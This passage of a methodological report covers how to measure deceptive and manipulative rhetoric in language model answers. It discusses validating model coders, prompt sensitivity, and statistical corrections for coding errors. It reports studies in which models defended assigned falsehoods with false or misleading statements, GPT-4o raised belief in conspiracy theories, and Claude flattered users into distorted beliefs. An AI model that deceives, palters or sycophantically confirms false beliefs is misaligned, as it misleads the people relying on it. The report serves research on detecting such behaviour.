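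They also read examples of what each classifier had flagged. The name-calling classifier could confuse a reported insult with the writer's own, as in a news story about fans who called a goalkeeper "useless". The appeal-to-fear classifier had difficulty distinguishing scaremongering from a factual report about earthquake risk, and the flag-waving classifier flagged phrases such as "our state" even in a message of sympathy. All three errors would matter for model answers, which often describe other people's opinions and real dangers.

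A model's annotations can be correct even when they match few human labels. In one of Jose and Greenstadt's tests, only 6% of GPT-3.5's marks for exaggeration matched a human mark, and they suggest that annotators may have missed some real instances. Kasner and colleagues judged 216 model annotations from the propaganda corpus and from a task on factual errors in generated texts, without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 49.5% fully correct, but the correct ones overlapped with the human annotations by only 51%, even ignoring the category. They judged a sample of crowd workers' annotations from the factual-error task in the same way and found only 45% correct.

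Researchers need to know whether human labels are accurate before using them to grade a model. If human coders miss many instances of misleading rhetoric, a model that finds those instances will appear less accurate than one that also misses them.

Most of these span results come from older models, so current ones may well do better. Recent models can still disagree considerably with each other, as the three that scored the *ASSERT* conversations did.

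### Expectations, shared errors and anchoring

A model coder told that an answer is wrong may be more likely to label parts of it as rhetorical tactics. Given two equally confident answers, it might code the confidence as an unverified claim only in the one marked incorrect. The study would then find more rhetoric in wrong answers partly because they were marked wrong. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) found a similar effect when they asked models to label political statements, as the name of the party behind a statement influenced the labels.

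Jones and colleagues told GPT-5.5 that the adviser was arguing for an assigned position which might be false, and asked it to look for deceptive strategies. This could have made GPT-5.5 more likely to label any adviser's answers deceptive. It may also have identified the wrong answers, since it is fairly capable in physics and probability. Withholding the answer key therefore doesn't fully hide whether an answer is correct. Researchers can test whether information about correctness affects the labels by having the model code the same answers with an accurate note about correctness, an inaccurate one and no note. Labels for a code such as flattery should hardly change.

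A model may also judge its own writing leniently. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tended to rate their own summaries higher than others did, and that this preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own text. The study concerned summary quality, so it is only indirect evidence about coding tactics. But Liang and colleagues used o3-mini to code answers from several models, including its own, so any leniency would make o3-mini look better than its competitors.

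Having a second model check the labels helps less if both models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, report that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of benchmark results, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Similarly, if a model invents a plausible citation, the model coding the text may make the same error and label the citation as genuine. Using several settings of one model, as Jones and colleagues did with GPT-5.2 while developing their tags, gives even less protection against shared mistakes.

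The coder's error rate can also depend on which model wrote the text. When Jose and colleagues asked three models for neutral articles, their classifier labelled 0% of GPT-4o's, 14.4% of Llama 3.1's and 24.5% of Mistral Small 3's as propaganda. Llama and Mistral may have written more propaganda, or the classifier may have misread their style. The human check covered only Llama's articles, so it can't show how accurate the classifier was on the other two models' articles. Jones and colleagues have the same problem when they compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 and human advisers, because their validation set covered only GPT-4.5.

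Kasner and colleagues found that models confused related categories and used a narrower range of categories than people did. This can change which tactic appears most common. Suppose 40 answers contain loaded language and another 40 contain name calling, but the model labels half of the name calling as loaded language. The share of answers with either tactic is still correct, but loaded language now appears three times as common as name calling (60 answers against 20). Coders are especially likely to misapply a broad label such as "misleading statements", so researchers should check which wrong labels a coder assigns as well as how many.

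The model can in turn bias people. In a second study, Liang and colleagues showed 300 people o3-mini's verdicts and reasoning and asked whether they agreed. On average, 96% agreed about empty rhetoric, 92% about paltering, 90% about weasel words and 89% about unverified claims. Agreement about empty rhetoric had been only 70% when readers judged the answers without seeing o3-mini's view. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning probably influenced people, which is a particular concern in a study of persuasive text.

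Sahitaj and colleagues report a κ of 0.84 between Llama 3.3 and the majority label of three annotators who had seen the spans and labels it suggested. They hid Llama's choice of main technique for the whole tweet, but the annotators could often have guessed it. In tweets with at least three marked spans, the first span's label matched the main technique about 77% of the time. For the roughly 10% of tweets where the annotators had no majority, the researchers used a random Llama prediction as the human label. The κ of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence of how well Llama would match people working independently. A fairer test would use the 355 tweets that people labelled without suggestions in the first study, which Llama also labelled.

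### The choice of prompt and model

A model can report very different amounts of the same thing depending on the prompt. Before their main study, Kasner and colleagues tried five prompts on 84 short texts, mostly to find factual errors. The table gives the average number of spans each model marked per text and its F1 against the researchers' own annotations.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3: spans per text | F1 | DeepSeek-R1 70B: spans per text | F1 |
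|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full guidelines, with a reason for each mark | 2.4 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| The same, without reasons | 2.2 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| The same as the first, with five worked examples | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.21 |
| The same as the first, with step-by-step reasoning beforehand | 0.8 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
| Without the detailed guidelines | 3.4 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

Llama's count is more than four times as high under the last prompt as under the one before it. When it was asked to reason first, its reasoning led it to leave real errors unmarked. Without the guidelines, it marked more spans but matched fewer of the researchers' own. DeepSeek-R1 varied much less. Worked examples raised Llama's score but lowered DeepSeek's, so advice about prompts may not transfer between models.

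Repeating one prompt wouldn't reveal this problem. Sahitaj and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 five times on each tweet while shuffling the order of the examples and definitions, and it chose the same main technique all five times for 94% of tweets. This suggests that the order had little effect on its choice, but the model could still have made the same mistake in all five runs.

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied how such choices affect a study's conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether a feature is more common in one group of texts than another. The conclusion differed from the one based on human labels for about one in three hypotheses with the leading models and about half with small models. Some differences found with human labels disappeared,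 some new ones appeared, and some changed direction.

The choice of model and prompt can distort a study's results, a problem called "LLM hacking". It can happen even to careful researchers who choose one reasonable model and prompt. More accurate models reduced the risk but did not remove it, and findings of small differences between groups were the most vulnerable. Someone who wanted a particular result could often get it by trying a few models and rewording the prompt.

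The wording of the coder's prompt can change the result when comparing answers from before and after preference training. Suppose training makes a model say "may" more often, partly from honest caution. A coder told to mark vague qualifiers would report more weasel words, while one told to exempt justified caution might report no change. It is best to choose the prompt using a separate set of answers, before looking at the comparison, and then report the results under other reasonable prompts and with at least one other coding model. A difference that appears with only one prompt or coding model is weak evidence that training changed the use of weasel words.

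### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a formal way to decide whether a model can replace human coders. A model passes if it matches people about as well as another person would, even if it doesn't match a perfect set of labels.

The test requires at least three people who have coded the same units, and the researchers recommend about 50 to 100 units. It works as follows for a yes/no code:

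1. Leave out one person, and compare both that person's label and the model's label with the labels of everyone else.
2. For each unit, record whether the model matched the others at least as well as the person did, and whether the person matched them at least as well as the model did. In a tie, both count as successes.
3. Calculate the share of units on which the model succeeded and the share on which the person succeeded.
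4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the model's lower cost.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They applied the test to six models on ten datasets and found that models could replace human annotators for some tasks but not others, depending partly on the prompt.

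The test improves on a κ with no standard for comparison because it accounts for how difficult people find the task. But it can be far too lenient for rare tactics. Suppose three experts all mark the same 6 of 100 answers as containing flattery, and a model never marks any. When one expert is left out, that expert matches the other two on all 100 answers, and the model matches them on 94. The gap between their shares, 1.00 and 0.94, is within the margin of 0.2, so the model passes despite missing every case of flattery. Researchers using the test for a rare code should also report sensitivity or give the flagged answers more weight.

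Passing the test also means little if the human coders disagree for bad reasons. If they can't see what a model left out, another coder who guesses about paltering may agree with them about as often as they agree with each other.

Neither of the main studies of model answers could use the test as designed, because Jones and colleagues had only two human coders and each reader in the Liang study judged only one answer. The design used by Jose and colleagues would allow it, since three people coded the same 200 articles.

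### Validating each code

An average across codes can hide a code that doesn't work, as the doubt classifier shows. Researchers should check each code separately against labels from people who haven't seen the model's labels, on answers that weren't used to develop the prompt. Those answers should come from every model and condition in the study. If the study compares correct and incorrect answers, for instance, researchers should report the coder's sensitivity and specificity for each group, because a coder that misses more flattery in correct answers will create a difference in measured flattery between the groups.

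As with two human coders, the four raw counts for each code are the most useful result. Researchers can use them to calculate sensitivity, specificity, κ and the direction of the errors, and need them to correct a prevalence estimate for coding errors. The sample must also contain enough positive cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a tactic occurs in 6% of answers, a random sample of 140 will contain about eight cases. A model that finds six of those eight has a measured sensitivity of 75%, but the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 93%.

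Each code also has particular errors to look for.

| Code | What the coder should see | What the validation should show |
|---|---|---|
| Weasel words | The answer and the information the model had | The coder leaves justified caution unmarked, in a sample with plenty of answers that contain no weasel words |
| Empty rhetoric | The user's question and the answer | Its labels match those of the intended readers, and it does not mark answers just for being long |
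| Paltering | The answer and all the facts given to the model | It changes its label when someone deletes an important drawback from an otherwise identical answer |
| Unverified claims | The answer and the source for checking it | It separates invented claims from true ones that merely lack a citation |
| Flattery | The conversation up to that point | It separates compliments from simple agreement or from acknowledging a point |
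| Appeal to authority | The full argument | It follows the codebook on whether citing an expert alongside other evidence counts |
| False statements | The answer and a fact-check | It finds false details in answers with the right conclusion, as well as in those with the wrong one |

The check for paltering is the most likely to need extra work. Kasner and colleagues say that span annotation is poorly suited to omissions and recommend combining it with other methods. Pairs of answers that differ by one deleted fact would be easy to make, and they would test the coder against a known omission instead of readers' suspicions that something was left out.

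## Sampling, base rates and correction for coding errors

Even a coder who made no mistakes would find different rates of the same tactic in different collections of answers. Statistical methods can correct for a coder's errors if researchers have suitable human labels, but a corrected rate from a sample of sales pitches still can't be used as the rate for answers to ordinary questions.

### Four sampling frames

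| Frame | Example | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios written to provoke a tactic | BullshitEval's sales and advice roles | How models or prompts compare in the same situations |
| Assigned falsehoods | An adviser told to defend a wrong answer | How a model argues for a position the experimenters chose |
| Natural errors on benchmark questions | A model's own mistakes on a test with an answer key | How tactics differ between right and wrong answers to those questions |
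| Real user conversations | A random sample of a chatbot's traffic | How often a tactic occurs when people use that chatbot |

Written scenarios produce many examples of a tactic with little effort, and every model gets the same scenarios. But their mix of situations, like that of the *ASSERT* conversations, doesn't reflect real use. In BullshitEval, for example, Liang and colleagues told the assistant about a product's weaknesses in a quarter of the scenarios. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated 6,000 everyday conversations with five models, in settings where persuasion wasn't expected. These conversations are closer to ordinary use, but their mix of topics may not match what people really ask.

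When researchers assign falsehoods to models, they can collect as many defences of wrong answers as they want and compare them with defences of right answers to the same questions. They also choose what share of the positions is wrong. In the Jones experiments, models openly conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend the truth. All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5. A model might hold on to its own mistake more or less firmly than to a falsehood it was told to defend, and these experiments can't show which.

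Natural errors avoid this problem. Researchers ask questions with known answers, let the model answer freely, and compare its mistakes with its correct answers. But a model makes more mistakes on hard questions, where hedging may be more appropriate, so a higher rate of weasel words in wrong answers could reflect question difficulty. Asking each question many times and comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would help control for this.

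Natural errors also become scarce as models improve. A model that scores 98% on 1,000 questions makes only 20 apparent errors. If the answer key is wrong for ten of the questions and the model answered those correctly, only ten of the 20 are real errors.

### Rates in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. About 62% of the chatbot's traffic that week used Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% Haiku 4.5 and 13% Opus 4.5.

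The researchers looked for conversations that could disempower the user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their moral judgments with the model's, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233 (7.35%). Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each of these effects in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

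| Measure | Rate |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Any moderate or severe potential, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
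| The same, for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness | About 5% each |
| The same, for software development | Below 1% |

None of these figures measures the prevalence of a rhetorical tactic. The scale for distorted beliefs comes closest, since the most common mechanism in conversations rated moderate or severe was flattering agreement with the user's existing views. False precision about unknowable things came next, and outright fabrication was rare. But the mild level of this scale covers a model that is "sycophantic or fails to challenge minor factual errors". Much ordinary flattery would therefore be rated mild and not appear in the table, so the 0.076% doesn't show that Claude rarely flatters people.

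The choice of severity level changes the rate considerably. The researchers summarized 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, which is about 0.48% of the sample and six times the rate for severe potential alone.

Errors by the model coder could also matter greatly at such low rates. The severe rate of 0.076% represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false severe ratings. To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations, with severe cases deliberately overrepresented. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are far too few to tell whether the false alarm rate was 1% or zero.

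The summaries describe many convincing cases, such as a model repeatedly confirming a user's belief that intelligence services were persecuting them, so errors are unlikely to explain the whole figure. But there were false positives. Among conversations flagged because the user treated the model as an authority, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users making the model call them "Master". The screening step, by contrast, lowered the estimates. In a test on 5,000 other conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues say their method does not give high-precision estimates, and the figures support at most a rough order of magnitude.

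Those 5,000 conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and they were not typical. The screener kept about 22% of them, three times the share it kept from ordinary traffic. The researchers also used over 500,000 conversations with this kind of feedback to study changes between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, but they couldn't tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different people had started leaving feedback.

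Researchers without access to a company's private traffic can sample public logs instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for sharing what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected in 2023 from websites where people tried out and compared chatbots. A random sample from either could give a sound estimate of how common a tactic is in that collection. The estimate might not apply to people using a current chatbot at work, because the users chose to visit those sites, some of them to test the models, and the models are now several generations old.

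### How the mix of answers sets the headline

Suppose a share w of the answers in a sample take the wrong position. The overall rate of a tactic is then

overall rate = w × (rate in wrong answers) + (1 − w) × (rate in right answers).

In the Jones experiments, the models made false statements in 94% of conversations with an assigned falsehood and 7% of those with an assigned truth. The two types were almost evenly split, so the overall rate was 51%. The table keeps the 94% and 7% rates fixed and changes only the proportion of each type.

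| Share of positions that are wrong | Conversations with a false statement | Of those, share in which the overall position is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 12% |
| 5% | 11% | 41% |
| 20% | 24% | 77% |
| 50% | 51% | 93% |

The last column gives the probability that an answer is wrong overall if a coder finds a false statement in it. If 500 of 10,000 answers (5%) take the wrong position, then at the Jones rates 470 of those 500 contain a false statement, but so do 665 of the 9,500 that take the right position. Of the 1,135 answers with a false statement, only 470, or 41%, are wrong overall. The share was 93% in the experiments because half of the positions there were wrong.

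These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for a deployed chatbot. The 94% includes advisers that only restated the wrong answer they had to defend. The lower rate depends heavily on which questions the experimenters asked. GPT-5 made a false statement in 4.8% of the conversations in which it defended the truth (23 in total), and 11 of those were about the billiard-ball question. Without that question, the rate would have been roughly half as high.

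Most tactics are poor warning signs of a wrong answer because their frequency differs much less between right and wrong answers than the frequency of false statements does. Suppose weasel words such as "may" occur in 40% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If 5% of answers are wrong, only about 7% of the answers with weasel words are wrong, so a reader who distrusted all of them would nearly always be distrusting a correct answer.

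The same formula can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative sample. If researchers know the rate of a tactic for each kind of question, and how common each kind is in real use, they can weight the rates accordingly. In the Claude figures, software development made up about 40% of conversations and had a rate of disempowerment potential below 1%, while the rate for relationships was about 8%. A companion app and a coding assistant could therefore have very different overall rates even if they used the same model. Weighting works only if the measured rates also hold in real use, and a rate measured in scenarios designed to provoke a tactic probably won't.

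### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests in 1978, and researchers now apply it to model coders. The correction uses the coder's sensitivity (Se), the share of answers with the tactic that the coder flags, and its specificity (Sp), the share of answers without the tactic that the coder does not flag.

Let θ be the true prevalence. The coder correctly flags a share Se × θ of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ). The observed rate, p, is the sum:

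p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp), and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a model coder with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 flags weasel words in 30% of answers. The corrected prevalence is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. In 1,000 answers, about 231 would contain weasel words. The coder would flag about 185 of these and about 115 of the other 769, for a total of 300.

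Small errors in the specificity can change the result substantially. If the specificity were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the corrected prevalence would be 17%, and if it were 0.90, it would be 29%. Changing the sensitivity by the same amount has a smaller effect: the corrected prevalence would be 25% at a sensitivity of 0.75 and 21% at 0.85. Specificity matters more when most answers don't contain the tactic, because there are more opportunities for false alarms than for misses.

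Researchers estimate specificity from answers that people have judged free of the tactic, and sometimes there are very few of these. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For a film dataset, the estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The readers in the Liang study left at most five of 30 answers unmarked for weasel words, so a correction for that code would be just as unreliable.

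A negative estimate means that the coder flagged fewer answers than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a better-supported example, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether different reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On 164 calibration pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (0.871) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (0.968). Its false-alarm rate was therefore 3.2%, and any observed rate of similarity below that would give a negative estimate. The researchers set such estimates to zero.

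They also widened their intervals to account for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of the 82 papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity that fitted the calibration data. The middle 95% of the results therefore reflects both this uncertainty and sampling error.

The correction cannot be used when a coder's flags are unrelated to the tactic, because the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is then zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists better-than-random judging as an assumption of the method. If a coder is only slightly better than random, the denominator is small, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the other estimates. The intervals can then widen sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

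The method also fails if the coder flags nothing at all. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model judge monitoring transaction agents flagged no problems in one batch of conversations. Other evidence showed that the judge caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns, so the lack of flags was weak evidence of how many problems there were. Where the judge did flag something, the researchers estimated that the true rate was three to six times higher, but called this only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They had measured sensitivity for whole patterns of failure and the observed rate for single turns of conversation. Sensitivity and the observed rate must use the same unit, so researchers reporting the share of answers with flattery need the coder's sensitivity for answers, not for spans.

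### When the coder's errors differ between groups

A coder that makes different errors in two groups of answers can create a large difference between them where none exists.

Suppose 20% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect answers contain an unverified claim, and the coder's sensitivity is 0.80 for both groups. Its specificity is 0.95 for correct answers but only 0.80 for incorrect ones, perhaps because a mistake in an answer makes the coder more likely to flag the answer's other claims.

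| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Correctly flagged | 16% | 16% |
| Wrongly flagged | 4% | 16% |
| Observed rate | 20% | 32% |
| Corrected with the group's own specificity | 20% | 20% |
| Corrected with the average specificity (0.875) | 11% | 29% |

The observed rate for correct answers is right only by chance, because the coder's misses and false alarms cancel out. Correcting each group with its own specificity removes the false difference of 12 points. Correcting both groups with the average specificity increases the difference to about 18 points, because this correction doesn't account for the groups' different specificities and divides the difference by a number less than one.

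According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using one calibration for several models is unreliable when the judge is more accurate for some models than for others. Calibrating each model separately avoids this, but it splits the human labels among the models, which makes each estimate less precise.

### Adding a random sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. A model codes all the answers, and people code a random sample of them. Researchers subtract the human rate in the sample from the model's rate in the same sample, then subtract that difference from the model's rate in the full collection.

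Suppose the model flags 30% of 5,000 answers. People code another 200 answers drawn at random from the same population and flag 24% of them, while the model flags 31% of the same 200. The model's rate is seven points too high in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 30% minus seven points, or 23%.

A refinement called PPI++ lets researchers decide how much to rely on the model's labels:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (model rate in the full collection − model rate in the sample)

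Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's labels. The best value depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones. In this example it is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 23.5%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and gives formulas for their variance. The table shows the results of those formulas for 5,000 model labels and 200 random human labels, with the error rates from the earlier example (sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.85) and a true prevalence of 23%.

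| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Model labels alone | ±1.3 points, but around 30% instead of 23% |
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.6 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±4.7 points |

The uncorrected model labels give the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true value. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone. Chen and colleagues proved that the original form of prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and it also performed better in their simulations of smaller samples. Even PPI++ brings only a modest gain here. Researchers would need about 305 human labels to match its precision without the model, so the 5,000 model labels improve precision about as much as roughly 100 extra human labels would. Labels from a more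 accurate model would improve it much more.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is still useful when researchers can't get a random sample of human labels from the population they are studying. Prediction-powered inference requires such a sample, but Rogan–Gladen can use sensitivity and specificity estimated from a different collection if the coder's error rates are the same in both. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore presents a Rogan–Gladen correction as robust to differences between the calibration data and the answers under study. It also offers a way to choose how many calibration examples of each kind to label, which can shorten the interval. The comparison of correct and incorrect answers shows that equal error rates are a strong assumption.

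Having people check a purely random sample of answers is inefficient for rare tactics, because most of the answers they read won't contain one. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with design-based supervised learning, which lets researchers give some answers a higher chance of human checking than others, as long as they select answers at random and record each one's chance of selection.

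The model flagged 1,500 of the same 5,000 answers. People check 100 of the flagged answers and find the tactic in 62, then check 100 of the 3,500 unflagged answers and find it in 7. Pooling the 200 human labels would give 34.5%, which is too high because flagged answers are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the 5,000 answers gives (0.62 × 1,500 + 0.07 × 3,500) / 5,000, or 23.5%.

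Design-based supervised learning does this by giving every answer a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / chance of being checked

The value of an unchecked answer is its prediction. In the simplest version, the prediction is the model coder's label, 1 or 0. Each flagged answer had a 1 in 15 chance of being checked, so if a person rejected the flag, the answer gets the value 1 − 15, or −14. This cancels the 14 unchecked answers it represents, which each still count as 1. In the full method, researchers first use the human labels to predict the right label from the model's label and other features of the answer, which makes the corrections smaller.

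Researchers can also use the corrected values in a regression. For example, they could test whether wrong answers contain more flattery than right answers of the same length, without assuming that the model coder makes the same errors in both groups. They would need enough human labels from each group to measure the difference.

### What correction cannot repair

Every method here assumes the human labels are correct. If people disagree about a code, the corrected estimate reflects the judgment of whoever did the labelling. Agreement on weasel words in the Liang study, for example, was close to chance. Suppose a strict reader finds weasel words in 40% of the 200 human-coded answers, while one who doesn't count honest caution finds them in 15%. With the model's rates from the earlier example, prediction-powered inference gives a prevalence of 39% using the first reader's labels and 14% using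 the second's. Both intervals would be fairly narrow, and they wouldn't overlap. More labels from either reader would narrow them further but wouldn't show which reader had applied the code correctly. The researchers would have to rewrite the definition or report the two readings separately.

Human labels can also be wrong in ways that agreement doesn't reveal. If people miss paltering because they can't see what a model left out, the correction won't account for those cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which the researchers acknowledge could bias the labels towards it. The judge would then seem more accurate than it was, and the correction would be too small.

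The prevalence of very rare tactics is hard to estimate even with good labels. At a prevalence of 0.076%, a random sample of 200 conversations has only about a 14% chance of containing any cases. Checking mostly flagged conversations helps remove false alarms, but it doesn't show how many cases the coder missed. In the Claude study, the screener set aside about 1.39 million conversations. If one in 10,000 of those contained a severe case, there would be about 139 additional severe cases. People would have to read tens of thousands of the conversations to estimate that number with any confidence.

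Privacy can rule out this kind of checking. To protect users, Sharma and colleagues didn't let anyone read the conversations in their main sample. They took their human labels from conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback instead, so they couldn't use prediction-powered inference. They could have tried a Rogan–Gladen correction, but only by assuming that Opus 4.5 had the same error rates in ordinary conversations as in ones that users had rated.

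## Tactics in correct and incorrect answers

Researchers can compare tactics in right and wrong answers by telling a model which position to defend or by collecting the mistakes it makes on its own. Most of the detailed figures come from studies that assigned positions, especially the work of Jones and colleagues, in which GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 advisers defended the right answer in 1,467 conversations and the wrong one in about 1,480.

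### Assigned true and false positions

Jones and colleagues report differences in five tactics. They give percentages for two of them, false statements and misleading statements, and odds ratios for the other three. The odds of a tactic are the number of conversations with it divided by the number without it. An odds ratio divides the odds under a false position by the odds under a true position, so a value of 1 means no difference. Figures marked "about" in the table are rough conversions between percentages and odds ratios.

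| Tactic | True position | False position | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 7% | 94% | about 200 |
| Misleading statements | 5% | 68% | about 40 |
| Acknowledging the other person's view | about 51% | about 63% | 1.68 |
| Appeals to general principles | about 36% | about 26% | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | about 57% | about 33% | 0.38 |

The converted percentages use each tactic's overall rate in the models' conversations as a baseline. They leave out the adjustments that Jones and colleagues made for the experiment and for whether the participant disagreed with the adviser.

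The gap in false statements is largely due to the tag's definition. The tag covers repeating the assigned wrong answer, so almost any adviser that argued for a wrong answer would receive it. In a separate check, the models failed to argue for their assigned position in 5.4% of the conversations about wrong answers. This is close to the 6% that contained no false statement, though these may not be the same conversations.

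The definition also widens the gap in misleading statements between correct and incorrect answers. One of the five strategies under that tag is urging the participant to choose a wrong option, so "You should pick B!" counts as misleading only if B is wrong. The rates of 7% and 5% for true positions are more informative, because they measure how often the models used deception that their position did not require.

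The definition of mathematics as a tactic does not depend on whether the answer is true, so that difference probably reflects how the models argued. A correct calculation leads to the right answer, so a model defending a wrong one has to avoid the calculation or get it wrong. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, and models told to argue for day 5 openly gave up in 54% of their attempts. But 21 of the 30 questions were about physics or probability, and how often models used mathematics varied greatly between questions. The difference could be much smaller for questions about history or medicine, where there is often nothing to calculate.

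The models acknowledged the other person's view more often when defending falsehoods, with phrases such as "I get why you'd think that, but...", though the reason is less clear. The estimated difference is only about 12 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the human coders less on this tag than on most others, so coding errors could explain some of the difference.

Jones and colleagues do not mention any difference between correct and incorrect answers in the use of flattery, personal questions, analogies or appeals to authority. Appeals to authority occurred in only 6.5% of the models' conversations, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in that tactic.

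Flattery and personal questions were more common when the participant already agreed with the adviser, while mathematics and appeals to authority were more common when the participant disagreed. This could confound a study of natural errors. If a model often goes wrong by accepting a user's mistaken belief, its wrong answers may contain more flattery simply because they agree with the user. Researchers would need to compare these wrong answers with right answers that also agree with the user.

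### Misleading statements without false ones

Jones and colleagues also checked whether advisers misled with true statements instead of false ones. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained a misleading statement but no false one.

The coding made this result likely even if models often palter. An adviser that supported a wrong answer entirely with selected truths would still receive the false-statement tag for stating the answer. Only about 90 of the conversations in which a model defended a wrong answer had no false-statement tag, so at most those 90 could have counted as misleading without being false. The tags also apply to whole conversations, so one false remark is enough to tag a conversation in which every other message misled with true statements.

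The two human coders also agreed poorly on misleading statements (κ = 0.36). Jones and colleagues suggest this may be because such statements are harder to identify than false ones. Coders may notice a misleading statement more readily beside an obvious falsehood. If so, they would mainly miss cases that could have raised the count above 51. Random coding errors would tend to shrink the gap between 5% and 68%, not create it, but GPT-5.5 may have coded arguments for wrong positions more strictly.

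The advisers also had permission to lie, so they had little reason to stick to true statements. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens without that permission. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. A model with web access then rated the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims rated below 40 as false.

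| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the conspiracy | False claims when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, lying allowed | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard model, lying allowed | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard model, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The same fact-checking method classed 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false. When told to be accurate, GPT-4o therefore argued for mostly false positions with claims that were mostly not false. It still raised belief in the conspiracy by 4.6 points on average on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points for the standard model that could lie. This looks a lot like paltering, although checking claims one at a time can't reveal what the model left out. The result is better evidence about whether a model can mislead without many falsehoods than the 51 conversations are.

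The 22.8% is also compatible with the much higher rate in the Jones experiments, because it is a share of claims and the Jones rate is a share of conversations. The standard model made about 12.6 checkable claims per conversation. If each had an independent 22.8% chance of being false, about 96% of conversations would contain at least one false claim. When the model argued against the conspiracy, only 4.5% of its claims were false, but the same calculation still gives 44% of conversations with at least one false claim.

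### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

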